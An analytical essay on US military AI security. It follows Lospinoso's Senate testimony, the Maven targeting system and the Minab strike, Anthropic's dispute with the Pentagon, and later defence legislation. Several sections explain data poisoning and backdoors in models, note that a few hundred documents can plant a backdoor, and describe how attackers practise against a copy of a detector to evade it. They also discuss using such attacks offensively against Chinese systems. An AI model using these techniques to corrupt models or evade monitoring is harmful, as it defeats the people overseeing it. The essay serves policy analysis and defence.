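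The Army would reply that it no longer leaves security until last. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say its teams continuously scan the software for a new battlefield command system, both during integration and once soldiers are using it. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing the system, said that building everything first and then taking it apart for security checks would take forever. This approach departs from the pattern Lospinoso described, at least for ordinary software flaws. It may do much less against poisoning, which can leave the code untouched, as it did with the engine alarm.

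### Maven and the school in Minab

The largest known use of AI in American targeting came in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

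Nobody alleges that Iran tampered with Maven. If the press reports are right, the information was old, and a model can process an old record correctly and still contribute to a strike on the wrong building. The case is therefore much closer to Lospinoso's written remark that AI is only as good as its data, and to his fear that people would rush. It is not evidence for his warnings about poisoning and adversarial attacks. A red team might well have passed the system, because the reported failures were in keeping records current and in listening to people who raised doubts.

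Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Anthropic was by then in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

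The courts have split over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

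The government's argument has some technical merit, since a developer who can retrain a model has the access that a poisoner would want. But this is true of any supplier that updates its models, and it was already true when the military began using Claude. If the danger is serious, the Pentagon fielded the model first and worried about the danger later, as Lospinoso predicted. The California ruling is a reason to doubt that security was the real motive.

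## What did he recommend, and would it work?

Lospinoso offered only one direct remedy for data poisoning and adversarial attacks. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he urged the country not to deploy AI algorithms broadly until it had fixed their weaknesses. He did not describe a test that a model should pass first, or suggest who should run it.

His other recommendations are scattered across the hearing, his written statement and the Associated Press interview:

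- Congress should require and fund data collection on every major weapon system.
- The Pentagon should own that data.
- The Pentagon should have clear metrics for how well its AI works.
- The military should use AI to detect intruders on its weapon systems.
- Humans should oversee AI, and AI should not make decisions in a lethal weapon system.
- The government should regulate AI to some degree.
- The United States should not pause AI development.

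Some of Lospinoso's recommendations are vague. He objected to AI in lethal weapons because it was nowhere near ready in 2023, so he might accept it later. He accepted that regulation was "unfortunately" needed because technical controls can't easily stop the kinds of misuse Matheny feared, but he proposed no specific rule.

In his written statement, Lospinoso also recommended ordinary security measures that don't need AI: several layers of defence, software patches, access controls and plans for handling incidents.

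The request for clear metrics is sensible but hard to meet, because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on ordinary data. A useful metric would have to measure how the model performs under attack, and that score depends on the attacker's skill.

### Securing first or fielding first

Sankar based his case for early fielding partly on a visit to Ukraine in February 2023, where he saw forces adopt AI in days, a step that could take years in the United States. He thought the Pentagon could develop rigorous tests only by adopting AI and trying to break it. He also warned against waiting for perfect data. He said people in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven targeting system, found out that the data was "garbage" only once they had algorithms to run on it.

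Sankar showed some concern for security. He told the senators that models fail abruptly outside the conditions that suit them, and that their makers should keep testing them after every upgrade. But he had a commercial interest in speed, since Palantir sells this kind of software.

The case for securing a system before deploying it is stronger for AI than for most software. A programmer can often fix an ordinary flaw by changing a few lines of code, but fixing a poisoned model may require finding the false data, removing it and training the model again. By then, soldiers may depend on the model, and an enemy may have had time to study it.

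But nobody in 2023 knew how to secure a model completely. Matheny asked the Pentagon to invest in general methods for evaluating the security and safety of AI systems before deployment, and he listed them among potential "moon shots". If Lospinoso meant that developers must remove every weakness before deployment, the military could have deployed almost nothing. He may have meant that they should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but then his recommendation was incomplete because he didn't say what level that was.

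His word "broadly" allows a compromise in which the military fields AI in stages. Sankar himself praised self-driving car makers for adding autonomy gradually. Matheny compared current systems to co-pilots in training, who should have to earn a pilot's licence.

For example, a model that predicts engine failures could start on five aircraft while mechanics carry on with their usual inspections. A red team could try to corrupt its records and live readings. If the model still worked well, the air force could extend it to a squadron, and only later let its predictions determine which inspections to skip. At each stage, someone would need the authority to withdraw it.

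This would let the military learn from use, as Sankar wanted, while limiting the harm from a mistake. It would work poorly against backdoors, which could stay hidden through every stage. Before the first stage, the Pentagon would therefore have to control who supplies the training data and who can change the model.

### More data, and more to protect

Collecting data from weapon systems would make attacks easier to find. Investigators can't reconstruct an intrusion if the aircraft kept no record of its internal messages. Records from a whole fleet would also help them notice when one aircraft behaves differently from the rest.

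Ownership matters too. If a contractor trains a model on data that the Pentagon can't see, the Pentagon can't check that data for signs of poisoning or use it to train a replacement.

However, a large store of data is also a target. Lospinoso wanted the military to move terabytes from the field to the cloud, and each transfer gives an attacker another chance to copy or alter something. Stolen records could reveal which aircraft are fit to fly, and altered records could poison every model later trained on them. Collecting more data also does not show which recordings have been tampered with.

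Sankar said at the hearing that a mandate to share all data was "great in theory", but that people would share only if the Pentagon could label the data, control who had access and limit what they did with it. Controls like these would also make poisoning harder, especially if the system recorded every change and who made it.

The Pentagon seems to have made limited progress on data since then. In March 2025 Dan Tadross of Scale AI told the same subcommittee that nearly all of the government's data was going unused, even though Congress had used several defence acts to try to make the Pentagon prioritise data that AI can use (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). Scale AI's business depends on preparing data for AI, so Tadross, like Lospinoso, was recommending something his company could sell. He also urged the Pentagon to put implementation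 first, which is closer to Sankar's position.

### The trouble with false alarms

Lospinoso wrote that several algorithms were already "very good" at detecting many kinds of cyberattack on weapon systems. He gave no figures, including the false alarm rate, which is the most important figure for such a detector.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious traffic samples and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If it checks 1,000,000 samples, of which 10 are malicious, it will raise about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

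Catching all 10 malicious samples would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. To make half of them real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. Otherwise operators may learn to ignore the detector, as they did with the constant warnings described in the 2018 audit.

Alerting the operator only when the detector flags two samples in a row would cut false alarms. If false alarms occur at random, a million samples will produce only about one such pair. An intruder who sends all 10 malicious messages together will almost certainly still set off the alert. But false alarms may not be random, because a failing sensor can produce a long run of odd readings. Lospinoso seems to have anticipated this, since he wanted models that could tell a maintenance fault from a cyberattack. An intruder who knows the rule can also spread the messages out.

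An intruder can also design each message to look normal. In the interview carried by SecurityWeek, Lospinoso acknowledged that hackers use AI to try to defeat malware filters, and his proposed detector is the same type of model. A 99% success rate against past attacks is weak evidence that the detector would stop an enemy who has obtained a copy and practised against it.

A detector could still be a large improvement on platforms that nobody monitors. It would be safer alongside fixed rules, such as one that blocks any command from a maintenance laptop while the aircraft is flying. An attacker can't weaken such a rule by poisoning training data, because the rule isn't learned from data.

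### Why he opposed a pause

A month before the hearing, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The signatories wanted researchers to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*. Rounds thought a pause would let rival powers get ahead, and he asked the witnesses whether other countries would join one.

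All three opposed a pause. Matheny thought an international pause would be close to impossible to verify, and wasn't sure that the United States would use the time well. Sankar asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days". Lospinoso called a pause "impracticable" and argued that adversaries would carry on, American industry would suffer and the United States would lose its influence over the ethics of AI.

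Lospinoso opposed a general halt to AI research, but he also told the Associated Press that developers "might not pause enough" to build AI securely. He wanted them to take more care before releasing a product, which each developer could do without the whole field halting research.

His argument about competition also counts against security testing. If the United States can't risk losing six months to China, a company or a military service will struggle to justify spending six months on security tests. Lospinoso added to this pressure himself when he used the heading "We Are Out of Time" in his written statement and urged the military to deliver AI "at the speed of action".

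He could have answered that an insecure weapon gives its owner no real lead. He came close in his written statement, where he said an enemy could defeat a fleet of fighters just by keeping them on the ground. But he was describing ordinary cyberattacks and did not extend the point to AI.

Matheny opposed a pause but gave the best argument for one at the hearing. He said that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that rivals could not steal their models. This is close to Lospinoso's principle of security first. But six months would probably not have been enough to deal with adversarial attacks, since DARPA worked on defences for years and some of the weaknesses remain.

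### Using the attacks against China

Lospinoso and Matheny both wanted the United States to consider using these attacks itself. Lospinoso reasoned that, as in cybersecurity, "sometimes the best defense is a good offense". He suggested research into poisoning and other ways of subverting an adversary's AI, and named China's social scoring and intelligence systems as possible targets.

Matheny went a little further. He wanted federal research into breaking other countries' models to slow their progress. The methods he listed included adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model inversion, which uses a model's answers to recover information about its training data. He said the United States was already seeing these tricks used against it, but he gave no examples.

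Research of this kind is useful for defense because a red team needs to know how the attacks work. But using the attacks against another country carries risks that neither witness discussed.

One risk is escalation. If China found that someone had corrupted a military model, it might not be able to tell a limited act of sabotage from preparation for war. A corrupted air-defence model might also fail in a way the attacker had not intended, such as firing at a civilian aircraft.

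Poisoned data can also reach models the attacker didn't mean to target, because developers in many countries collect text from the same public web and reuse one another's datasets and models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which makes an attack on a Chinese language model look easy, but the same documents could end up in an American one. An attacker with access to a private Chinese database could avoid much of this problem, though getting that access is a harder intelligence operation.

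The techniques may also spread, because a victim that discovers an attack can study it and use it in return. A country that puts AI into many of its own weapons has a lot to lose if that happens.

Damaging a social scoring system, the example Lospinoso chose, doesn't necessarily stop officials from relying on it. They might instead punish different people, including some they would have left alone under the original system.

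### What Congress did next

Congress passed several measures that resemble Lospinoso's advice, but there is no public evidence that he influenced them. In July 2023, three months after the hearing, the Senate added four AI amendments to its version of the annual defence authorisation act. They included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and a study of weaknesses in military AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*.

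The Potomac Officers Club's *Senate FY2024 NDAA Amendments Require Department of Defense to Address AI Threats* names four sponsors, including Rounds. He had listened to Lospinoso's testimony, but he was already concerned about AI security. Manchin asked the witnesses for written proposals, which might show more, but none appears to be public.

The final act, passed in December 2023, appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). Congress gave the Pentagon a year to finish the study and 120 days to plan how to protect its models and data, issue guidance on AI performance metrics and clarify the human role in lethal uses of AI. The Pentagon also had to develop a bug bounty programme if money was available, but did not have to run it.

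Congress addressed attacks on AI more directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025). Section 1512 required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, or by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and model theft by extraction, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review its practices and report any gaps to Congress by 31 August. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) does not name data poisoning. Whether the Pentagon met either deadline does not seem to be public.

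Section 1513 does list data poisoning, as a supply-chain risk. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for its AI and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update, also due by 16 June. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Officials who share Sankar's sense of urgency could use that clause to keep the requirements light.

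Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues in *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) that the two sections could help the Pentagon prepare for outsiders or insiders who poison training data. Whether they do depends on what the Pentagon writes, since Congress left the technical details to it.

Section 1533 is closer to Matheny's proposal for evaluation and Lospinoso's for metrics. It gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to complete a framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). According to an analysis in Lawfare, the framework might focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests, because the Pentagon's leaders want to accelerate AI, but Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cybersecurity.

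Congress has moved slowly towards the monitoring of weapon systems that Lospinoso wanted. The 2026 act includes a demonstration of real-time monitoring on weapon systems, intended to improve both cybersecurity and maintenance, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. This falls far short of the requirement for every major system that he asked for.

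In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed adding at least three more platforms and continuing the demonstration until September 2028. Its draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The reports could provide the missing evidence about real attacks, at least to officials with access to them. Another proposal would speed up the approval of AI models.

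Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so these proposals could change or disappear.

### Voluntary guidance and its limits

The NIST vocabulary of attacks, published in 2025, is not binding. Vassilev and colleagues also describe defences, but they caution that many come without guarantees and that making a model more robust can make it less accurate. A developer could follow their advice carefully and still have a model that someone can fool.

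Parts of the NIST document could gain legal force if Congress refers to it in a statute. A Senate bill drafted in July (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the ways to subvert an AI system, and cites the document for others. It also includes a section on testing the most advanced models before their public release.

In May 2025 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies issued guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. It is also voluntary, but much more practical than anything Lospinoso proposed. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, restricting who can change it, and using digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

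These measures would stop some poisoning. If someone added false readings to a ship's engine records after the crew had stored and hashed the records, the hash would no longer match. But if the attacker had tampered with the sensor, the readings would be false before the crew hashed them, and the hash would still match.
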